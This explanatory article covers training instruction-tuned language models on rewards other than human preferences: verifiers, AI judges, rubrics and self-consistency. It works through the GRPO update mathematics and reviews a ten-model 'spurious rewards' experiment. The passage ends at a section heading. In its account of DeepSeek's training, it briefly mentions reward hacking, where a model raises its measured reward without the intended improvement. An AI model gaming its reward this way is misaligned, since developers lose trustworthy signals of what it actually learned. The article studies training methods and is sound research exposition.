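# Training instruction-tuned models on rewards other than human preference data: results across model families and sizes, costs and side effects

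## Rewards that do not come from human comparisons, and how models are trained on them

A language model is a neural network that continues text. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained on example answers, so that it responds to a request instead of just continuing the text. To improve such a model further, developers usually ask people to choose between pairs of answers, then train the model to produce answers like the chosen ones. Developers can instead base the reward on other signals: the result of a program that checks the answer, the verdict of another language model, a score on a list of criteria, or how much the model's own answers agree with each other. These signals don't require paying people to compare answers. However, a reward that improves one model may do little for a model from another developer, or for a larger or smaller model from the same one.

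### From next-token prediction to human preferences

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Parameters are the numbers inside the network, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It may be able to answer a question well, but nothing in its training favours doing so over, say, continuing with three more questions.

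The next stage is instruction tuning. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them on about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The training objective is still next-token prediction, but developers normally compute the loss only on the answer's tokens and mask the request's, so that the model learns how to respond and not how to ask (Lambert, *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training). Datasets have grown a great deal since InstructGPT. Lambert estimates that the instruction-tuning data of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, contained about 300 million tokens, and that the reasoning data of Olmo 3, about a year later, contained about 20 billion.

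Writing a good answer takes a lot of work, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Lambert's example is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer includes Rayleigh scattering and the shorter wavelengths of blue light, while the other is a vague statement that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the first, and the pair goes into a human preference dataset.

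The developer then trains a reward model on such pairs. This is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, a score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to people's choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, because both depend only on the gap.

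In the last stage the developer uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are only reliable on answers similar to its training data. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and used a further 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Their contractors preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Results like these made preference training the standard that any other reward has to meet.

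Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: if one maximises a reward $r$ under the penalty just described, with strength $\beta$, the best possible model $\pi$ relates to the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

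The term $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference of their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on nothing but the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

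Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is largest when the model ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one, and it shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO and reward models both use pairs of answers, and a person, a program or another language model can label the better answer in each pair. The kind of reward a model was trained on therefore depends on who or what produced the labels, not on the name of the algorithm. A non-preference reward is one that does not come from people's judgments of the answers. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users leave in a chat product are not non-preference rewards, because they are human judgments, even though each rates a single answer rather than a pair.

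### Four other sources of reward

A verifier is a program that checks an answer and returns pass or fail. For mathematics problems, DeepSeek had its model put the final answer in a box so that a simple rule could compare it with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training with this reward and a smaller requirement about format raised a base model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use trained reward models at this stage because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

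Verifiers also work outside mathematics. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote a short Python function to check each of dozens of constraints that a user might attach to a request. If the answer must mention a given word at least three times, for instance, the function counts how often the word appears. Training on a verifier's results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and Pyatkin and colleagues call their version for instruction following IF-RLVR.

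An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers. DeepSeek used one for general requests that no program can check. It generated pairs of answers and had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times, shuffling the order because judges tend to favour answers in a particular position. It prompted the judge to write its own answer before looking for mistakes in the other two. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear margin, and trained a reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs as one would on human pairs. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

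Training on an AI judge's preferences is often called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work from 2022 that used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Such mixtures are common, so a method described as using "AI feedback" may still include human comparisons. Human judgments can also have an indirect influence, because the judge is typically an instruction-tuned model whose preferences partly reflect any human judgments used in its own training.

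A checklist, or rubric, breaks a request into criteria so that an answer can be graded on each. InFoBench, a benchmark that Pyatkin and colleagues describe, evaluates models this way by splitting an instruction into its smallest constraints and having an AI judge rate the answer on each one. The same grade can serve as a training reward. For a user who wants an alcohol-free tiramisu recipe for four, the criteria might be that the quantities suit four people, the recipe contains no alcohol, and the steps come in a workable order. An answer that meets two of the three would score 0.67. A verifier could not easily check any of these criteria, and a judge asked only which of two recipes is better might miss an alcoholic ingredient such as marsala.

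The last source of reward is the agreement among a model's own answers, or its confidence in them, which requires no reference answer or second model. The developer samples several answers to a question, treats the most common final result as correct, and rewards the answers that reached it. This should work at least sometimes, because majority answers tend to be better than single ones. DeepSeek's model scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 with one answer per problem and 86.7% with a majority vote over its answers. But if five out of eight answers are 42 and the correct result is 40, the reward strengthens the mistake. A variant rewards answers to which the model assigns high probability instead of taking a vote, and it has the same weakness when the model is confidently wrong.

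### One step of GRPO

Whatever the source of the scores, much of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to update the model's parameters from them. DeepSeek introduced GRPO for a mathematics model in 2024. The older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict how much reward an answer will earn, and compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO compares it with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so it does not need the prediction network. The main argument for GRPO is the memory this saves. In a comparison that DeepSeek published in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, PPO at its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO on a set of mathematics problems, but nearly caught up after careful tuning.

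A step starts with sampling. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt; DeepSeek used 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. The verifier, judge or other source gives each answer a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes for each answer an advantage, the amount by which it did better or worse than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{SD}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and SD is the standard deviation of its rewards. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right and earn 1, and the other six are wrong and earn 0, the mean reward is $2/8 = 0.25$. For rewards of 0 and 1, with $k$ right answers out of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{2\times 6}/8 = 0.433$.

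| Answers | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantages sum to zero because two of 1.73 balance six of −0.58. A right answer has a larger advantage in magnitude than a wrong one because right answers are rarer in this group. Each advantage applies to every token of its answer, so training makes a sensible line of algebra in a wrong solution less likely, along with the mistake that made the solution wrong.

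The update then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the rest, within limits. GRPO compares the probability of an answer under the changing model with its probability under the model that wrote it. Call this ratio $\rho$. The quantity to maximise is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20% if it is right, or fallen by 20% if it is wrong. This clipping limits how far a single group of answers can move the model. DeepSeek chose $\varepsilon = 10$ in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, so that only very large increases were clipped, and reported that low values cut off the update for many tokens while high ones can make training unstable. A separate penalty, as in preference training,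 discourages drift from a reference model.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and so is every advantage. The same happens if all eight are right. The denominator is also zero in both cases, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant in its account of GRPO, which avoids dividing zero by zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, though the penalty may still move the model back towards its reference.

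Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the general case exactly. For right-or-wrong rewards, before clipping and the penalty come into play, the update from one prompt is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions in parameter space that make the right and the wrong answers more likely. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation again. With eight answers it is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 for two right, 0.331 for one right, and zero for none.

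If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group succeed or all fail with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, this wastes fewer than 1% of groups on a problem the model solves half the time, and 66% on one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick estimate the waste at 44% on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. The same training set therefore holds more usable signal for one model than for another, regardless of the reward's quality.

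Two variants treat the standard deviation differently. DAPO discards the unanimous groups and samples others. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the advantages in the example stay at +0.75 and −0.25. The argument for leaving it out is that dividing by a small number inflates the weight of questions on which the answers hardly differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that without the division, hard questions with only a few right answers weigh less, and those may be the ones worth learning from. The inflation is a particular worry with an AI judge, because slight noise in its scores can become a full-sized update. If a judge scores four answers 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.81, the division turns these scores into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if two answers had failed and two had passed.

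The formula does not depend on whether the rewards are correct. If a coin toss decides whether each answer gets 1 or 0, almost every group will contain both scores, in roughly equal numbers, and the updates will be about as large as GRPO can make them. Their directions are random and should cancel out over many steps, apart from a bias that clipping introduces. Large updates and training curves that move a lot are therefore not evidence that a reward carries information.

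### What it means for a reward to generalise

A reward generalises if training on it improves models other than the one on which its inventors tried it. For each model the evidence is the change on held-out tests, meaning tests whose questions, and preferably whose kinds of task, were absent from training. That change needs something to stand against, and there are three candidates:

- the same model before training, which shows whether the procedure as a whole helped;
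- the same model after equal training on a control reward, such as a coin toss, which shows whether the information in the reward helped;
- the same model after training on human preference data, which shows whether the reward can replace the usual method.

These can disagree, and not only through noise. Two invented models show how.

| | Before | New reward | Control reward | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
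| Model A | 50 | 60 | 59 | 55 |
| Model B | 50 | 52 | 44 | 58 |

On model A, the new reward raises the score by ten points, five more than preference data does. A meaningless reward does nearly as well as the new one, so almost none of the gain came from knowing which answers were right. Training may have made the answers longer or brought out a behavior the model already had. On model B, the new reward raises the score by only two points, but the control run with a meaningless reward lowers it by six, so the information about which answers were right was worth eight points. A developer who already has preference data would still use it for model B. Comparing only the scores before and after training would wrongly make model A look like the stronger evidence for the new reward.

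Comparisons between verifier rewards and preference data also depend partly on the choice of benchmark, which can reverse the result. Pyatkin and colleagues used their constraint verifiers to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been through instruction tuning and DPO. Its score on constraints absent from training rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark graded by an AI judge, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Training on a reward for constraint satisfaction can thus reduce response quality, whereas preference data tends to favor it.

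The preference comparison is the hardest of the three to find done properly, because it needs the same starting model, similar prompts and a similar amount of training. Pyatkin and colleagues compare GRPO with DPO on the same prompts, but they built the DPO pairs with their verifier, so this tests two algorithms on one source of reward. Their Tülu model had also already been through DPO, so its gains show what a verifier adds on top of pairwise training, not whether it could have replaced that training.

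A new model family and a new model size are also separate tests. A family is a set of models from one developer that share most of their pretraining data and design, such as Qwen2.5 or Llama 3. Changing the family changes the pretraining data, and therefore the behaviors that a reward can strengthen. DeepSeek, for example, says that its base model was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and that this exposure enabled the model to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Changing the size within a family leaves the pretraining data mostly the same but changes how often the model succeeds, which determines how many groups contain both successes and failures.

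Few experiments vary both model family and size. Ouyang and colleagues trained three sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, all of them GPT-3. Pyatkin and colleagues covered three families, with the Qwen and Llama models at 7 and 8 billion parameters. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tabulates attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results. Among them, Mini-R1 started from a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, Logic-RL from one with 7 billion and SRPO from one with 32 billion. These three cover a tenfold range of sizes but don't show whether the same rewards would work on Llama. They also differ in more than size, because SRPO started from a base model and the other two from instruction-tuned ones.

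## Five rewards tried on ten models: the spurious-rewards experiment

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same training procedure with different rewards and models. They first tested two mathematics models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The larger one improved by 29 points on a mathematics test when it was rewarded for correct answers, and by 21 points when a coin toss decided the reward. They then tested eight more models, and the random reward almost never helped those from other developers' families. The team, mostly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, released the paper in June 2025 and revised it in February 2026. It appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

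### The rewards and the training runs

Every reward in the experiment is either 1 or 0. From the most informative to the least, an answer earns 1 in these cases:

- its final result matches the known correct result;
- its final result matches the majority vote of 64 answers that the model wrote before training;
- it contains a final result in a box, whatever is in the box;
- a coin toss comes up heads;
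- its final result matches a result known to be wrong.

The coin toss carries no information, and the last reward seems even worse, since a correct answer can never earn it. To get the wrong labels, Shao and colleagues compared the model's majority answers with the correct ones and kept only the questions on which the majority was wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12, but 30 of the model's 64 answers are 15 and only 20 are 12. An answer of 15 then earns 1 under both the majority-vote reward and the wrong-label reward. The two rewards differ only in their questions, because majority voting also covers those that the model usually gets right. The wrong-label run therefore used a smaller and harder set of problems than the other four, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this difference from that of the reward.

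The problems came from DeepScaleR, a public collection with known answers. Each step used 64 questions and 16 answers to each, so a 300-step run sampled about 307,000 answers and took around a day on eight A100 GPUs. Shao and colleagues trained the models using GRPO, with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. They left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model because it would have made the effect of the reward harder to isolate.

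The experiment tested the models mainly on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from algebra, number theory and other fields, with each model answering each problem once. It also used questions from the AMC, an American school competition, and the harder AIME, averaging scores over eight attempts at each question.

### What happened to Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Before training, this model of 7 billion parameters solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

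| Reward | Score after 150 steps | Score after 300 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.2 | 78.5 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 76.5 | +27.1 |
| Wrong label | 73.6 | 73.5 | +24.1 |
| Coin toss | 65.0 | 70.8 | +21.4 |
| Boxed answer | 71.4 | 63.2 | +13.8 |

On 500 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about two points, so the correct-answer reward's lead over the majority-vote reward could be chance. Its 7.7-point lead over the coin-toss reward is very unlikely to be chance. But the coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain, so only those 7.7 points came from information about which answers were right.

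The order of the last two rows depends on when training stops. The boxed-answer reward was ahead by six points at step 150 but behind by almost eight at step 300, because the model trained on it got worse in the second half of the run while the one trained on the coin toss kept improving. The boxed-answer reward was also ahead in an earlier draft. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, published in May 2025 by co-author Nathan Lambert, gives +19.8 for the boxed answer and +15.8 for the coin toss. The other three rewards kept their order, so that order and the rough size of the gains are more reliable than any single figure.

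Shao and colleagues also set the chance of a random reward to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points each time. At 0.001, the probability that a group of 16 answers contains a rewarded one is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or 1.6%, so on average only about one question in each batch of 64 produced an update. The model still improved, though at a different speed. With the chance set to zero, the model did not change, as expected from the formula for the advantage. Runs with different random seeds also improved, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which biases updates towards whatever the model already tended to do.

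### Which rewards worked on which models

The ten models come from three families. Four are the mathematics and general versions of Qwen2.5, each in sizes of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Another four are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B. The last two are the Allen Institute's OLMo2-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, another name for instruction tuning. Only three of the ten are instruction-tuned, and none of those is a Qwen model.

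| Model | Instruction-tuned | MATH-500 before training | Rewards that brought a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | no | 49.4 | all five |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | no | 36.2 | all five, the coin toss only after 100 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 41.6 | all but the coin toss |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | no | 3.0 | all but the coin toss |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | yes | 36.8 | correct answer, majority vote |
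| OLMo2-7B | no | 9.0 | correct answer |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | yes | 21.4 | correct answer |

The boxed-answer, wrong-label and coin-toss rewards generally did not improve the remaining three Llama models, and even the better rewards helped them far less than they helped Qwen. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse when Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers or wrong labels.

Rewards for correct answers, majority votes and wrong labels raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 30.6 points on average, more than the mathematics model of the same size gained on average from all five rewards. The coin-toss reward did not bring the general models such large gains, and it was the only one of the five that separated them from the mathematics models.

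The pattern might reflect how good each model was at the start rather than its family. Majority voting gives some support for this, because the labels come from the model's own votes. OLMo2-7B, which solves 9% of the test, will produce many more wrong labels than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solves 49%, so the reward gives it less information. But starting scores cannot explain everything. Qwen2.5-1.5B began at 3.0, below OLMo2-7B, and still gained from wrong labels and boxed answers. Such a low score probably reflects answers in a form the scoring program could not read more than poor mathematics, which would leave a lot of ability for any kind of reward to bring out. OLMo2-7B also began low, but only correct answers changed its score much.

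The two OLMo models, which share their pretraining, offer the most useful comparison for instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning more than doubled the starting score, from 9.0 to 21.4, but rewarding correct answers was still the only approach that clearly worked. In this family at least, pretraining seems to have mattered more than whether the model had learned to follow instructions.

The coin-toss reward helped the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model within about 50 steps. It took more than 100 steps to help the smaller one, which gained only 4.9 points on the AMC questions. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models retain more from pretraining that a meaningless reward can bring out, but two sizes of one family are weak evidence for this.

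### Training on a single problem

Shao and colleagues also tried an existing method that trains repeatedly on one problem and rewards the correct answer. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, three fewer than training on the whole DeepScaleR collection. In most cases it brought no gain on Llama and OLMo. Majority voting on the test questions themselves followed the same pattern.

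This is weaker evidence about model families than the main experiment. All ten models trained on the same problem, although the original paper on the method recommends choosing a different one for each model. Shao and colleagues also left out a term of the original loss that rewards varied answers. These changes could matter a lot, since their version took Qwen2.5-7B to 54.8 on MATH-500, while the model released with the original paper scores 71.2. If changes in the set-up can lower a Qwen model's score by 16 points, Llama might have done better with a problem chosen for it.

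### Newer questions and models with earlier reinforcement learning

MATH-500 is older than all ten models in the experiment, so its problems may have been in their pretraining data. The AIME 2025 questions were written after the last of the models was released, so they give the clearest test of whether the gains extend to new problems.

On the 2024 competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct answers, 10.3 from boxed answers and 10.2 each from wrong labels and the coin toss. On the 2025 competition, the rewards other than correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, clearly behind correct answers. Both are AIME exams of the same kind, so difficulty alone does not explain the contrast. However, each has only 30 questions, so reliably solving one more adds 3.3 points, and Shao and colleagues warn against interpreting differences below about two points.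 Read cautiously, the results suggest that most of the gain from spurious rewards on older tests did not carry over to new questions, while much of the gain from correct answers did.

The effect also faded on models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues trained three of these for 100 steps with the correct-answer, boxed-answer and coin-toss rewards: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, which is built on Llama3.1-8B. The two Qwen models hardly improved with any reward, including the one for correct answers. Tülu 3 gained a little on MATH-500 with the correct-answer reward and did clearly better with it than with the other two.

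These three runs may matter more than the famous one to anyone who wants to improve a finished instruction-tuned model. The famous 21-point gain from random rewards came from training a base model. The instruction-tuned version of that model, which Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning, had little left to gain. Shao and colleagues think it had reached its ceiling under this kind of training, but they allow that better data or a better algorithm might still raise it.

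### How much of the gain was there before training

The starting score of 49.4 is open to dispute because it depends on the prompt. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different prompts and no additional training. Qwen's default prompt gave 49.4, a plain label introducing a math problem gave 55.8, and two prompts from other research groups gave 61.6 and 63.2. A paragraph of "lorem ipsum", or dummy Latin text, gave 68.8, two points below the score after 300 steps of training on coin-toss rewards.

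Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this the main point of their critique of seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that in most of the seven, the score before training is well below what Qwen's developers or independent evaluators had measured, and that in quite a few cases the trained model does worse than the untrained one does when tested properly. They attribute the low scores to things like the prompt, the sampling temperature, the limit on answer length and the way a program extracts the final answer. If they are right, training mostly teaches the model to cope with the test's format. They concede that some of the official scores come from prompts with worked examples, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

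Answer format cannot fully explain the differences in score between prompts. The scoring program could read 84.1% of the answers under the dummy Latin prompt and 93.1% under one of the other groups' prompts, yet the Latin prompt scored seven points higher. The critique still undermines the size of the headline gains. Three of the prompts led to similar scores after training on the same reward, so a run that began at 63.2 instead of 49.4 had about 14 points less to gain.

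An error in the starting score affects the comparison between rewards much less. All five runs on a model started from the same parameters and used the same prompt, so the error shifts all five gains equally. The 7.7-point gap between rewarding correct answers and rewarding by coin toss is the same whatever the right baseline is. A control reward is therefore worth running even when researchers trust their baseline, and the summary of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML recommends it as a routine check, along with tests on several model families.

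### What the comparison can settle, and later attempts to repeat it

All ten models were trained with the same data, algorithm and settings, so when a reward raises Qwen's score by 24 points and lowers OLMo2-7B-SFT's, the cause must be the models themselves or how well the settings suited them. Either way, the experiment shows that success on Qwen does not predict success on other models. Shao and colleagues cite ten recent papers whose conclusions rest largely on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

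The experiment is a weak guide to which rewards an instruction-tuned model needs. All the tests are in mathematics, and no model has more than 8 billion parameters. OLMo was tested in only one size, and the two Llama sizes come from different releases. None of the runs used human preference data, so the experiment provides a control reward but no comparison with the usual method. The amount of training was also small. Lambert writes in Interconnects that academic projects of this kind use far less computing power than the leading laboratories, and he expects larger runs to teach models new behaviour.

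Later papers disagree about which models, if any, improve when trained on random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used fair coin tosses as rewards for models of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and reports gains in Llama and QwQ as well as in Qwen-Math. QwQ also comes from Alibaba, so Llama is the only independent family among these. Some of the models had also been distilled, meaning trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, which may have given them more ability for a random reward to bring out than the Llama models in the original experiment had. The paper also cites experiments by Oertell and others in which random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered scores. Oertell and others attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

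Researchers who accept the gains on Qwen disagree about their cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attribute them to test problems the model had memorised. Chen and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot fully explain them if Llama improves too.

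## Why the same reward improves one model and not another

Memorised test questions could explain why a coin-toss reward raises Qwen's score but not Llama's. So could a useful habit from pretraining, a bias in GRPO's clipping step, or a starting score that was too low. These explanations overlap, and several may apply to the same model. When a reward does carry information, its effect may also depend on how well it distinguishes between the answers a particular model writes.

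### A habit of writing Python

Shao and colleagues found that, before they trained it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, although it had no way to run the code. They call this code reasoning. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), for example, the model wrote a short program, made up the program's output (10.816653826391969, which is correct) and then gave the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$.

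| Model | Answers with code | Right with code | Right without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The paper reports Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code as 28.0% in the text and 35.0% in a table, but only the lower figure fits the model's overall score of 49.4%. The Llama models, OLMo2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote code. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT almost always did, and were less accurate with code than without it, though OLMo2-7B-SFT's 40.0% accuracy without code is based on only ten answers.

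With most of the rewards, training raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code to about 90% within 15 steps. With the coin toss, the share rose more slowly, to as much as 95.6%. With the correct-answer reward, it jumped at first and then declined. After 150 steps, 237 of the 500 answers contained code, compared with 325 before training, yet the score had risen to 78.2. That reward evidently improved the model's reasoning in plain language too.

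The habit of answering with code can explain about ten of the 21 points the model gained in the coin-toss run. If each style of answer had kept its original accuracy, raising the share with code from 65% to 95.6% would have taken the score from 49.4 to about 59.5. This calculation probably understates the effect, because the model did better than average on the questions where it changed style. At step 150, accuracy on questions where it had switched from plain language to code was up from 23.9% to 69.0%, while accuracy on questions where it used code both times had slipped from 61.2% to 57.8%.

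### Forcing the habit and forbidding it

The model might write code only for the easier questions, in which case more code would not help. To check this, Shao and colleagues made each model begin its answer with a sentence proposing to solve the problem in Python. Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4 to 64.4 and the 1.5-billion-parameter version from 36.2 to 60.4. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41.6 to 22.2. The two instruction-tuned Llama models, which both started at 36.8, fell to 15.2 and 8.2.

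Part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 15-point gain may come from moving away from a bad default prompt, since dummy Latin text in the prompt raised the same model's score to 68.8. The losses in the other models are harder to dismiss, and they show that a style of reasoning that helps one model can badly hurt another.

Shao and colleagues also trained models with a reward of 1 for any answer containing the word "python". Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its answers after 20 steps, and its score rose by at least as much as it had with the forced opening. Models outside the Qwen2.5-Math line improved little.

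They then did the reverse and withheld the reward from any answer containing "python". On Qwen2.5-Math-7B the boxed-answer reward stopped working, as the habit explanation predicts. But the wrong-label reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller gain than before on the harder competition questions. Rewards for correct answers also still worked. Shao and colleagues think other habits also contribute, such as repeating less, which they say training can easily bring out.

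The most useful result for choosing a reward comes from OLMo2-7B-SFT. The boxed-answer and wrong-label rewards had made this model worse, but they raised its score by 8.9 and 5.5 points once Shao and colleagues added the condition that responses contain no code. The condition helped by steering the model away from a style it was bad at, not by making either reward better at identifying correct answers.

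### How clipping could give noise a direction

A habit explains what improves, but not why a coin toss would strengthen it. Suppose first that GRPO did no clipping. Each token in an answer contributes $A\,\nabla\rho$ to the update. Here $A$ and $\rho$ are GRPO's advantage and probability ratio, the latter taken for a single token, and $\nabla\rho$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. A coin toss takes no account of the answer, so $A$ is independent of $\nabla\rho$. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so their average is zero as well, and

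$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla\rho] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\rho] = 0$$

The updates therefore cancel out on average, even if most of the rewarded answers are right, because most of the penalised answers are then right too.

Clipping breaks this balance. With a clip range of 0.2, positive advantages stop counting above $\rho = 1.2$ and negative ones below 0.8, so beyond either limit only one of the two opposing pushes remains. Writing $\mu$ for the average positive push, $P(A>0)\,\mathbb{E}[A\mid A>0]$, Shao and colleagues derive an expected update of

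$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.8\\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2\\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

Clipping tends to return a token's probability to the allowed band. The limits of that band are multiples of the token's old probability. Since no probability can exceed 1, a token that was already likely enough can't cross the upper limit, so the effect of clipping isn't neutral.

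| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.08 (out of reach) |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A token that starts at a probability of 0.9 never gets the downward push, because its probability would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible. It gets only the upward push, when its probability falls below 0.72. The same is true of any token that starts above $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. A token that starts at 0.05 gets the downward push as soon as it passes 0.06. Over many updates, likely tokens should become likelier, and the model should do more of what it already tended to do.

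Together, the habit and this bias explain why the coin-toss reward in the ten-model experiment helped the Qwen mathematics models but not the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. A reward that strengthens a model's most common style of answer should help if that style is also its better one, as it is for the mathematics models. Qwen2.5-7B writes code 92% of the time and does worse with it, so strengthening that style should not help.

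### Random rewards without clipping

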